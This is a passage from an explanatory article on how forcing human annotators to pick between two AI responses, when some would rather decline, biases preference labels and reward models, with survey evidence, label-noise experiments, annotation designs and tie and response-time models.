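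*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers two models of careless annotators. In one, annotators label at random some of the time, which is the mixture formula with q = 0.5. In the other, carelessness shrinks every score difference by the same factor.

If all of the reward model's score differences shrink by the same proportion, this does little harm, because a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty on how far the language model drifts from its starting point. Uneven shrinkage is harder to correct. If annotators are undecided more often about medical advice than about recipes, the reward model will learn smaller score differences for medical advice, and training will do less to improve the language model's answers there.

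### When the order reverses

Suppose the willing choosers prefer B, so p is below 0.5. Forced labels favour A if P is above 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from P gives the condition:

(1 − d)(p − 0.5) + d(q − 0.5) > 0

If would-be deferrers lean towards A, we can rearrange this as:

d / (1 − d) > (0.5 − p) / (q − 0.5)

The left side is the number of would-be deferrers for each willing chooser. The right side is how far the willing choosers lean towards B divided by how far the would-be deferrers lean towards A. With p at 0.45 and q at 0.7, the right side is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The order therefore reverses when d is above 20%, which is more than one would-be deferrer for every four willing choosers.

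Even an extreme lean among annotators who would rather defer can't reverse a strong preference among the rest. If a fifth of annotators would defer and all of them picked A when forced to choose, the labels would still favour B as long as more than 62.5% of the other annotators chose B.

### Why more labels don't help

More labels bring the observed share closer to P, but they don't bring P closer to p. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for how many labels it takes to detect a preference 90% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for significance:

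n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance from an even split. Establishing the right order takes about 42 labels for a 75% preference. If guessing reduces the preference to 70%, the developer can still establish the order by collecting about 24 more labels, for a total of about 66. But the score difference will still be too small, and collecting more labels won't correct it.

For the false 54% preference, δ is 0.04 and n is about 1,640. With 100 labels, a developer would find a significant preference only about one time in eight, and would probably conclude that the two responses were about equal. With 10,000 labels, the false preference would almost certainly be significant. For the reversed preference, n is only about 1,050.

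These labels can come from many similar pairs, because a reward model learns from them together. In NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 comparisons, the false preference would be detectable if as few as 4% of the pairs compared an all-round response with a bold one.

### Separating the three quantities

Forced labels give a developer one number, P, from which to work out three. If 55% of labels favour A, all of these explanations fit:

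| d | p | q | What the willing choosers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | – | A, slightly |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.5 | A, a little more strongly |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 | B, slightly |

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for feedback on single responses, such as likes, where the rates at which noise flips labels generally cannot be identified from the noisy feedback alone. Its equation for flipped labels has the same form as the mixture formula. In the bottom row of the table, forced choice has the same effect as flipping 28% of preferences for B and 12% of preferences for A.

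*CleanRM* avoids the problem by assuming that the developer also has a few labels known to be correct. That assumption fits mistakes better than indecision. The paper illustrates noise with one response that offers practical help and another that offers empathy. It supposes that the true preference is for practical help, so an annotator who picks empathy has given a noisy label. But if an annotator can't rank the two responses, an expert may not be able to tell which label is correct either.

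Researchers could estimate d, p and q by giving one group a forced choice and letting another group defer. The second group's answers give d and p, and q follows from the formula. But solving for q means dividing by d, so small errors in P become large errors in q. With d at 0.2 and p at 0.5, each group would need about 4,700 labels to estimate q to within ten percentage points. The dual-response design described earlier would need only about 400 comparisons, because the same people give both answers.

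### How many annotators would defer

Tie rates are the closest available substitute for d. The 21.1% median for closely matched models on Chatbot Arena seems to come from only six pairs. Across all pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median was 11.4%, and a tenth of pairs had rates above 22.9%.

The figures are higher in a much larger log, the 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Besides picking a winner, voters could choose "tie" or "both are bad". *RSI Arena* (2026) offered the same options for four days, online and at a conference. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who judged answers to their own questions, could choose "about the same" but had no button for rejecting both.

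| Data | Valid judgements | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 1,795,852 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| *RSI Arena* | 1,291 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 821 | 18.0% | not offered |

The memory study had screened its pairs for substantial differences, so an unscreened set would probably have produced more ties. The tie rate also depended on which model wrote the responses. Under the study's ordinary instructions, participants judged the two responses about the same in 21.1% of GPT-5.2's pairs, but only 9.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

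Ties are more common between related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found ties in 44% of Arena votes between versions of one model, 43% between sizes of one model, and 35% between unrelated models. These figures appear to count "both are bad" as a tie. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses from a single language model. Such responses are likely to be at least as similar as those from related models, so d may be higher for training data than for Arena as a whole.

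### Why a tie rate isn't a deferral rate

Many ties come from people who find the comparison easy to judge. For example, a voter can confidently call a tie when two models both correctly name the capital of Australia. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 Arena questions. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Someone who finds two answers equally good may not mind picking one at random, so tie rates could overstate how many people would defer.

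Tie rates could also understate how common indecision is, because undecided people don't always report a tie, as Gerasimou's gift-card experiment suggested. An undecided visitor to Chatbot Arena can leave without voting, and the log contains only votes.

Researchers disagree about to what extent ties show that two models are closely matched. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between draws and how close the two models' ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a clear relation, with fewer ties in pairs whose other votes were more one-sided (a correlation of −0.575). The results may differ because Tang and colleagues' draws, which made up 30–40% of votes, seem to include "both are bad" votes. People can reject both responses even when one is much better than the other.

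The share of people who reject both responses also changes over time. Chen and colleagues followed the same pairs of models and found that "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Ties hardly changed, so the increase came from votes that would once have picked a winner. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. A developer who measured d one year couldn't assume it would hold the next, even for the same responses.

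Safety data may contain many more pairs that annotators would reject. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to write prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the resulting pairs, but the annotators still had to choose one.

A reasonable range for d is 10% to 35%. The low end is near the tie rates in *RSI Arena* and in the smaller set of Arena votes, and the high end is near the share of all Arena votes that didn't pick a winner. The 40% in the reversal example is above this range, though not above the rate for versions of one model.

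### A range for q

The evidence on q is much weaker. Several papers assume, without measuring it, that people without a clear preference split evenly. Liu and colleagues make this assumption for careless annotators, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests that casual users of a chatbot might pick either of two models with equal probability.

Meta's labels for Llama 2 offer some indirect evidence. Annotators had to pick a response, but they could give it the weakest grade, "negligibly better/unsure". Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models, each tested on its own kind of data, agreed with about 55% of the labels at this grade. For "significantly better" labels, agreement was 94% for the safety model and 81% for the helpfulness model. Annotators who gave the weakest grade therefore picked the response with the higher score only slightly more often than chance. Their choices may not have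 been random, though, because reward models make mistakes and annotators could lean heavily towards a feature that has little to do with the scores.

Chatbot Arena votes provide limited evidence of which response people would pick when they dislike both. As standards rose between January and August 2024, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by about 14 points, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about the same amount. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed at about 66.5%. If the missing decisive votes would have split evenly, losing them should have raised this share by about four points, but the margin of error allows a rise of only two. This implies that roughly 59% to 74% of the missing votes would have gone to the stronger model.

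These voters therefore seem to have had much the same preferences as everyone else, and forcing them to choose would have added information as well as noise. That doesn't show what people do when they are torn between two good responses, or whether they tend to favour cautious, long or all-round answers, which would bias the labels.

The only figure for a particular kind of response is 59% for all-round options, which comes from a simulation and so isn't a measurement either. If A is whichever response is favoured by the people who would have deferred, we can assume q is between 0.5 and 0.7, but the upper limit is a guess.

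The table shows how large a false preference these ranges produce when the willing choosers are evenly split. The figures in brackets are log-odds.

| Would defer | q = 0.55 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% (0.02) | 51.0% (0.04) | 52.0% (0.08) |
| 20% | 51.0% (0.04) | 52.0% (0.08) | 54.0% (0.16) |
| 35% | 51.8% (0.07) | 53.5% (0.14) | 57.0% (0.28) |

In most of this range, forced choice would reverse only very slight preferences. With 20% deferring and q at 0.6, it could overturn a majority of up to 52.5% among the willing choosers. With 35% deferring and q at 0.7, it could overturn a majority of almost 61%.

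### Labels that annotators don't recognise

The choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* gives reason to doubt that requiring annotators to explain their choices, as NVIDIA did, would expose labels with no preference behind them. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. For four of the pairs, participants were shown the response they had rejected on the next page, told they had selected it, and asked why it was better.

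Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In 42 cases they justified the response they had rejected by citing details from it. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which was wrong, for being "specific and accurate".

In 69 cases, participants gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered it without objecting to the swap. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response. The page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice, and people can have a real preference between two unfamiliar texts and still forget which was which. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that 91% of the labels were meaningless. But the 42 cases show that a specific, fluent reason is poor evidence that the annotator preferred that response.

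### Training on wrong labels

The same paper trained reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs after swapping some of the labels at random. The models came in two sizes, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A coin flip changes a label only half the time, so swapping 10% of labels is equivalent to having 20% of annotators guess.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share guessing | Fall in the small model's accuracy |
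|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the original annotator chose. It barely changes at first as more annotators guess, because guessing shrinks score differences without reversing them. The average score difference is more sensitive. For the small model, it halved when 16% of labels were swapped, which is equivalent to about a third of annotators guessing. For the larger model, it halved when 33% were swapped, equivalent to about two thirds guessing.

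Other experiments also found that reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset with different amounts of random noise, and describes the decline in performance as graceful. The model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, was 84.3% with clean labels and 53.2% when every label was random. Its safety scores stayed at 74% or higher at every lower noise level.

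*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the true scores. The paper's scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels need more samples before the errors average out. By design, these errors favoured neither response.

Random label errors may still bias the scores. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 when 10% were swapped and 0.29 when 30% were. As the signal about quality weakened, the small model relied more on length. With half swapped, the labels contained no information, but the model's scores still tended to rank responses by length. Undecided annotators who split evenly could therefore strengthen a bias in the scores even if none of them shares it.

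Errors do more damage on close pairs. In the paper, swapping every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences changed which response the small model preferred in 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences changed 23%. This is worrying because annotators are probably undecided mostly on close pairs, but reversing every label is much harsher than guessing and closer to a strong bias toward the wrong response.

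Weaker reward models also pick worse responses. *Aligning to Illusions* used a language model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and selected the response that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The benefit of choosing from many responses shrank as label errors increased, and disappeared when half the labels were swapped. The damaged reward models' own scores for their selections still rose with the number of responses available, so those scores did not reveal the problem.

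None of these experiments tested labels in which undecided annotators lean towards one kind of response. A reward model would probably learn that lean as it would any other preference, and models that learned it would score higher on the usual accuracy test. In the reversal example, a model that ranks the all-round response first agrees with 55% of forced test labels, while a model that matches the willing choosers agrees with only 45%.

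Estimates of label error in existing datasets don't help much in finding d or q. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program that flagged as suspicious 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF, and 48% in SHP, which is based on votes for Reddit comments. A label can look suspicious because the annotator guessed, made a mistake or has unusual taste. A program that could hardly predict people's preferences would also flag close to half the labels.

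### Comparison with other errors

The false preference of 54% equals about 28 points on the Elo scale, which chess players and Chatbot Arena use for ratings. Chen and colleagues report that the average model on Arena gained 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. At that rate, 28 points was less than two months' progress.

Giving each model a single score can cause errors of a similar size. Bakshi and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Voters seem to favor the stronger of two closely related models more often than the models' scores predict. This error comes from the statistical model and would remain even if every voter had a firm preference.

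Length bias is harder to compare because *Aligning to Illusions* measures it as a correlation. Its participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels 56.1% of the time, as we would expect if about two thirds of people preferred the same response in every pair. Scores would then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.65. If half of all responses were all-round and half were bold, a false difference of 0.16 would produce a correlation of about 0.12 between the type of response and its score. Across the table of false preferences, the correlation ranges from about 0.02 to 0.22.

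The bias from forced choice could therefore be negligible, or about as large as the 0.16 correlation between length and score. Not all of that correlation is bias, since longer responses are sometimes better. If undecided annotators choose the longer response, forced choice is also one cause of length bias, and adding the two biases together would count the same labels twice.

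## Changing what annotators are asked

A developer can't learn how many annotators would rather decline (d), or which response those annotators favour (q), by collecting more forced labels. The developer has to change the task. Some changes only help measure the error in the labels, while others also reduce it. All of them take more of annotators' time or leave the developer with fewer labels.

### Separate ways to decline

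Letting annotators decline to choose keeps out labels from people who have no preference, along with any noise or bias those labels would add. The developer also loses any information those labels would have contained.

Annotators who decline to choose need separate buttons for "equal", "cannot compare" and "both bad", because equality, indecision and rejection call for different treatment. With a single button, someone who knows that both answers to a question about tomato plants are wrong would give the same response as someone who has never grown a tomato. "Cannot compare" would still cover both indecision and having no opinion, so it needs a follow-up question.

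Developers need neutral labels to learn which pairs annotators find equal. But *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely allow indifference, because a neutral label seems to carry no useful information about the pair.

Annotators can call both responses bad and still state a preference. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, had annotators judge whether each response was correct and then say which they preferred. The researchers could still use the preference when most annotators found both responses wrong. Judging correctness separately works for questions with correct answers, but it wouldn't help Tom weigh candour against kindness.

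### Does a way out invite people to skip the work?

The main objection to these buttons comes from survey research. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were most drawn to no-opinion options. They concluded that such options encourage people to skip working out what they think, which shrinks the sample without improving the remaining answers.

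Annotators may be more tempted than survey respondents to decline to choose. If an annotator earns the same for every pair, and comparing two responses takes a minute while declining takes five seconds, she can decline 12 pairs in the time she would need to compare one.

Krosnick and colleagues used data from face-to-face and telephone interviews held around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a similar test online, where many annotators work. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered a random half a "don't know" button. That half declined to answer 15% of the time, ranging from about 6% on some issues to 38.5% on the estate tax. The other half knew they could skip questions but had no such button, and they skipped only 10 times out of 19,240. A developer who mentions skipping in the instructions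 but doesn't provide a button would probably learn very little about d.

People who gave an opinion when they could have said "don't know" were also surer of their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. This suggests that at least some of those who declined were unsure rather than lazy.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of q for survey respondents. When people had to choose, 67.3% of answers supported the policy, which was the majority position on each issue. With "don't know" available, 58.8% did. If everyone else answered the same way in both groups, the 8.5-point difference came from the 15% who would have declined, so about 57% of them supported the policy when they had to choose. That estimate has a margin of error of at least six points, so these respondents may have been close to guessing. Among people who gave an opinion, support differed by about one point between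 the two groups, which could be due to chance.

Some groups shifted more than the average. Among people who knew least about politics, about half favoured keeping the estate tax when they had to choose, compared with 39% of those who gave an opinion when they could say "don't know". Even if 60% would have said "don't know", random answers from them would have raised the share only to 46%. The people who would have declined may have leaned towards keeping the tax, although the margin of error of about eight points means guessing could also explain the result. Forced choices could affect annotators in a similar way when they judge subjects they know little about.

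People also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to effort or knowledge. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research in which a "don't know" option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. Annotators might avoid sensitive comparisons in the same way.

Others like being neutral. *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues, 2025) reports studies of 1,873 people and finds that some regard neutral opinions as better in themselves. This preference differs from wanting to hear both sides, and it was associated with biased reactions to messages arbitrarily labelled "moderate". The studies concerned attitudes, not choices between two texts, but an annotator with this preference might press "equal" after careful thought, in which case making her work harder wouldn't change her answer. If she had to choose, she might favour whichever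 response sounded more balanced.

### Useful answers from an apparently undecided judge

Discarding the answers of people who would rather decline is wasteful if those answers are often right. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found something like this in an AI judge. When GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it saw the two responses together and could answer A, B or "TIE", it called a tie in only 3.9%.

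In 3,662 pairs, the judge had given both responses equal scores although the dataset's reference scores favoured one. When asked to compare these pairs directly, it chose one response 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were closest to 94.1% where they were furthest apart. The judge could still have called a tie, so the choice wasn't strictly forced.

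The judge could therefore have a basis for choosing even when it gave two responses the same score. But a tie on a coarse scale is different from indecision. The judge may have given both responses 85 because it rarely gives 86. The experiment didn't test people, and an accuracy of 78.5% doesn't rule out bias, because most of the wrong answers could have favoured the longer response, for example. The result still gives developers a reason to keep forced answers until they know how good those answers are.

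### Asking twice

Market researchers' dual-response design keeps the forced choice and adds follow-up questions about declining. After picking a response, an annotator says whether she would have declined to choose if she could. If so, she also says whether the responses were equal, impossible to compare or both bad.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the all-round and bold responses to the gardener in this way:

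| | Picked all-round | Picked bold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not have declined | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Would have declined | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Everyone | 63 | 37 | 100 |

In the table, d is 30% and q is 21 out of 30, or 70%. The developer would see only the last row with forced choice, or only the split in the first row and the 30 people who declined with an ordinary decline button.

An estimate of d for a single pair is very uncertain. If two of five annotators would have declined, the estimate is 40%, but the true figure could be from about 5% to 85%. Developers can get a more precise estimate by combining similar pairs. With 400 comparisons and a d of 20%, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

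Consumer research shows that the extra question can be worth the time it takes. Hung and colleagues found that dual response made their estimates 30% more efficient than a single question with a no-choice option. Comparing dual response with forced choice matters more in annotation, because forced choice already gets a pick from every annotator. If comparing two responses takes a minute and the second question takes five seconds, the developer gets about 8% fewer comparisons for the same money.

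Brazell and colleagues also checked whether a no-choice option changes which products people prefer. In two studies, adding or removing it made little systematic difference to the products' relative appeal, and they concluded that researchers could use dual response without biasing their estimates. This is some evidence against the large shifts that Dhar and Simonson reported. But the studies estimated preferences across many combinations of features, so they could have missed a tendency to choose products that are average on every feature. Shoppers' use of the no-choice option was more closely related to how unattractive the products were than to how difficult the choice was. If annotators are similar, "both bad" may be the reason they give most often.

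The second question needs careful wording. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis* that choosing "none" assumes some knowledge of what else is available. A shopper who declines a laptop can keep her money or look elsewhere, but an annotator has no such alternative. "Would you rather not have chosen?" could make her think about how unpleasant the task was, whereas "Did you have a reason to prefer one response?" asks about her judgement. Developers should test different wordings before treating the answers as d.

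Dual response largely answers Krosnick and colleagues' objection, because annotators have to choose before they can decline and so save no effort by declining. They may still choose carelessly. They may also be reluctant to admit that they had no reason for their choice, which would make d look too small.

Reversing the order of the questions would avoid that last problem. Annotators would first choose or decline, and those who declined would then have to pick. But they would soon learn that declining leads to more work, and some may object to choosing after saying they can't. Elkjær and Wlezien later asked people three of their questions again in the other format, so some who had said "don't know" had to take a side. One of them complained that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

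### Making it slightly costly to decline

Developers could also discourage careless skipping by charging for it, as Gerasimou did in the gift-card experiment. They could mix in questions with known answers, which Liu and colleagues call golden questions, and pay a bonus for answering them correctly.

Suppose an annotator earns 10 cents for a correct answer to one of these questions, nothing for a wrong answer and 6 cents for declining. Choosing earns her 7 cents on average if she is 70% sure of her answer, but only 5.5 cents if she is 55% sure, so she should decline when she is less than 60% sure. If declining earned less than 5 cents, she should always choose, because even guessing would earn her 5 cents on average, and the task would in effect be forced choice again.

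This only works when one answer is clearly right. Nobody can mark Tom's choice between candour and kindness as right or wrong, and paying him for agreeing with other annotators would encourage him to guess what they think. Asking him to spend as much time declining as choosing would be safer. Wang and colleagues required annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and a developer could require the same for "cannot compare". Annotators who can't explain their difficulty might then pick a side to avoid writing, so the developer should check whether the requirement changes the labels.

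### Repeating and reversing pairs

Showing people the same pair twice measures how noisy their labels are. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports reruns of eight political science experiments in which people chose between two described options, such as candidates or housing developments. After five choices, people saw the first pair again with the sides swapped. They chose the same option 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across experiments. None of the 9,472 participants in all the researchers' surveys reported noticing a repeat.

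Suppose each answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two independent answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Solving for τ gives:

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 77% implies that about 13% of answers are wrong. The formula assumes that every annotator has a preference and sometimes misreports it, so when some annotators are undecided, τ combines their guesses with other annotators' mistakes.

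Clayton and colleagues expected people to be less consistent when the options were similar, complicated or internally mixed, such as a candidate with both liberal and conservative policies. They found no systematic effect except in artificially extreme cases. They also found little evidence that inattention explained the inconsistency, so screening out careless annotators might not help much. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found much lower agreement on AI responses when participants expressed only a slight preference. Developers should therefore repeat a random sample of pairs, not just the ones that look difficult.

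Swapping the sides in only half of the repeated comparisons would show how many annotators choose by position. Someone who always picks the left-hand response agrees with herself when the sides stay the same and contradicts herself when they change. If the other annotators are equally consistent in both cases, the difference between the two agreement rates is the share who always pick by position. For example, if agreement were 78% on unswapped repeats and 72% on swapped ones, that share would be 6%.

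### Showing only two responses

Developers can remove context effects within a task, where other responses influence a comparison, by showing annotators isolated pairs instead of lists to rank. An annotator may still remember responses from earlier pairs. Isolated pairs also let her decline one comparison without abandoning a whole ranking.

Judging pairs separately takes more reading than ranking. An annotator who ranks four responses reads four texts and produces six comparisons, but judging those six pairs separately means reading 12 texts, three times as many. For nine responses, it is eight times as many. Developers could have annotators judge only some of the pairs, but they would then get fewer comparisons.

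Context effects in shopping experiments were weakest when the options were hard to reduce to numbers, so the case for replacing all rankings with isolated pairs is weak. A developer could instead have other annotators judge a random sample of the ranked pairs in isolation, which costs less. If their preferences match the rankings, the developer can keep using rankings.

Scoring responses one at a time removes context more thoroughly, but it can hide small differences. Landesberg's AI judge lost most of the distinctions between responses this way, and people who score using only a few round numbers might too.

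### Dividing a fixed budget

Money spent on repeats can't be spent on new comparisons. The table shows this trade-off for a developer who can afford 10,000 judgements and whose annotators give the same answer to 75% of repeated comparisons, which implies a τ of about 15%. The second column compares the random error in estimates from the non-repeat judgements with the error if all 10,000 were new comparisons, assuming that repeats add nothing to the estimates.

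| Repeats | Increase in random error | Margin of error for agreement | Margin of error for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 8.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 2.1% | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 11.8% | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

A thousand repeats is a reasonable choice. It also lets the developer compare four kinds of prompt, with 250 repeats and a margin of about four points on τ for each.

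The developer must also decide how many people should judge each new pair. Wang and colleagues used three to five. Suppose the developer wants to estimate how often annotators prefer all-round responses to bold ones, and the true share averages 55% but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. For the same total number of judgements, the estimate has about 15% more random error with three people per pair than with one, and about 28% more with five, because a new pair adds information about other prompts as well as other people.

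Some pairs still need several annotators, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether people disagree about the same responses. One allocation would be:

- 7,000 pairs judged once
- 400 pairs judged by five people each (2,000 judgements)
- 1,000 repeats by the same annotators, half with the sides swapped

This covers 7,400 different pairs, compared with 2,000 if five people judged every pair and nobody judged the same pair twice. A developer who plans to remove disputed pairs, as NVIDIA did, would need more annotators per pair. Using dual response throughout would reduce all these numbers by about 8%.

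### An experiment to settle the matter

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned annotators of AI responses to forced and unforced versions of the same task. Such an experiment would need three groups judging the same pairs. One group would have to choose a response, another could also answer "equal", "cannot compare" or "both bad", and the third would use dual response.

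The pairs should make different explanations predict different results:

| Pair | What it would test |
|---|---|
| All-round or bold, equally risky, usefulness matters most | Whether undecided people play safe or go by the most important attribute |
| Candid or kind | Whether people decline more when each response has its own advantage |
| Equally good, one longer | Whether undecided people favour length |
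| Both seriously flawed | Whether people who reject both still agree on which is worse |

With about 2,100 labels per group for each kind of pair, the researchers could compare the dual-response group's first answers with ordinary forced choices, with a margin of error of three points. If 20% would have declined, the same labels would measure q to within about five points. The whole experiment would need about 25,000 judgements, or 500 people comparing 50 pairs each. At a minute per pair, that is about 420 hours of work. It would need somewhat more judgements if each person's answers were strongly related to one another.

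The value of q for each kind of pair would show whether forced choice adds mainly random noise or systematic bias. If the people who choose freely in the second group differ from those in the third group who say they wouldn't have declined, the option to decline itself changes how people judge, as Parker and Schrift argued.

To find out which labels train better reward models, the researchers would need a test that doesn't favour any of the three formats. They could ask the people who wrote the prompts to use both responses and report later which helped more. The gardener, for example, could say which answer helped her work out what was wrong with her tomatoes. The researchers could then train one reward model on each group's labels, with the same annotation budget for each, and compare how well the models predict these reports.

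## Changing the statistical model fitted to the labels

A developer can change the formula that turns labels into scores even after collecting millions of forced labels, when it is too late to change the task. Each correction to the formula assumes that annotators make a particular kind of error, and it helps only if they do.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability at all. In an extension that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge calls a tie when two responses seem to differ by less than a threshold, η. Write Δ for s(A) − s(B), and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

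P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − η)

P(tie) = σ(Δ + η) − σ(Δ − η)

Davidson's extension of 1970 treats a tie as a third answer with its own weight. The probabilities of the three answers are proportional to:

A preferred: e^s(A)

B preferred: e^s(B)

Tie: ν × e^((s(A) + s(B)) / 2)

Both models make ties more likely as the scores get closer, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out. In the table, η is 0.41 and ν is 0.5, so that in either model 20% of annotators call a tie when the scores are equal.

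| Score difference | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.10 | 15% | 18% |
| 2.20 | 7% | 13% |

The effect of discarding ties, which is the usual practice, also depends on the model. In Davidson's model, the odds of A against B are the same with or without ties, so discarding them loses information but doesn't bias the scores. In Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining labels are too one-sided, so a true score difference of 1.10 would be estimated as 1.30.

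Several papers apply these models to language-model training. *TODO* (2024) follows Rao and Kupper to learn from three-way labels, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into direct preference optimisation. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits for reward learning, but had no human-labelled dataset with ties for testing. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) generalises Davidson's model to compare options on many features at once.

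People in the film experiment deferred more often when their ratings of the two films were close, which supports part of what these models assume. But Gerasimou found that dislike of both films explained deferral better for most pairs, and tie models can't represent dislike. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chance of a tie in either formula, so two excellent responses are as likely to tie as two terrible ones with the same gap in scores.

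To represent rejection, a developer can give "both bad" a fixed score, c, as in the standard model that Gerasimou fitted to the film choices:

P(both bad) = e^c / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^c)

If c is 0, annotators reject both responses 16% of the time when each scores 1, and 58% of the time when each scores −1. The reward model can then learn how good each response is, as well as which is better. As before, this requires separate buttons for equality, indecision and rejection.

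### Response times

Annotators' response times may show how strong their preferences are without any extra work from them. The simplest evidence-accumulation model, the drift-diffusion model, has a single running total of evidence that starts at zero, drifts towards the better response at a rate v, and also varies at random. The annotator picks A if the total reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a.

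Suppose we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The total at the moment of choice is then a times the choice, so its average is a times the average choice. The random variation averages out to zero, so the average total must also equal v times the average time. Therefore:

a × average choice = v × average time

average choice / average time = v / a

The model also implies that people pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2av. With a set to 1, the model gives:

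| Share picking A | Average choice | Average time | v / a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 2.30 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.29 | 3.45 |

A developer would need a great many labels to tell a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, but the average response time is about a third shorter for the stronger preference. It is only 9% shorter for a 75% preference than for an even split, so response times add the least information on pairs where annotators are likely to be undecided.

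Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, in a system that asks people to compare options and tries to find their favourite within a time limit. They fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated the system's questions and the participants' answers. The system made fewer errors when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

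*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the method to neural-network reward models, which usually have only one label per pair and so have to predict the average response time. It introduces a loss in which small errors in the predicted time have almost no effect on the scores. Training with this loss beat ordinary training on about 500,000 generated images. The researchers simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows that the method works if people behave as that model assumes.

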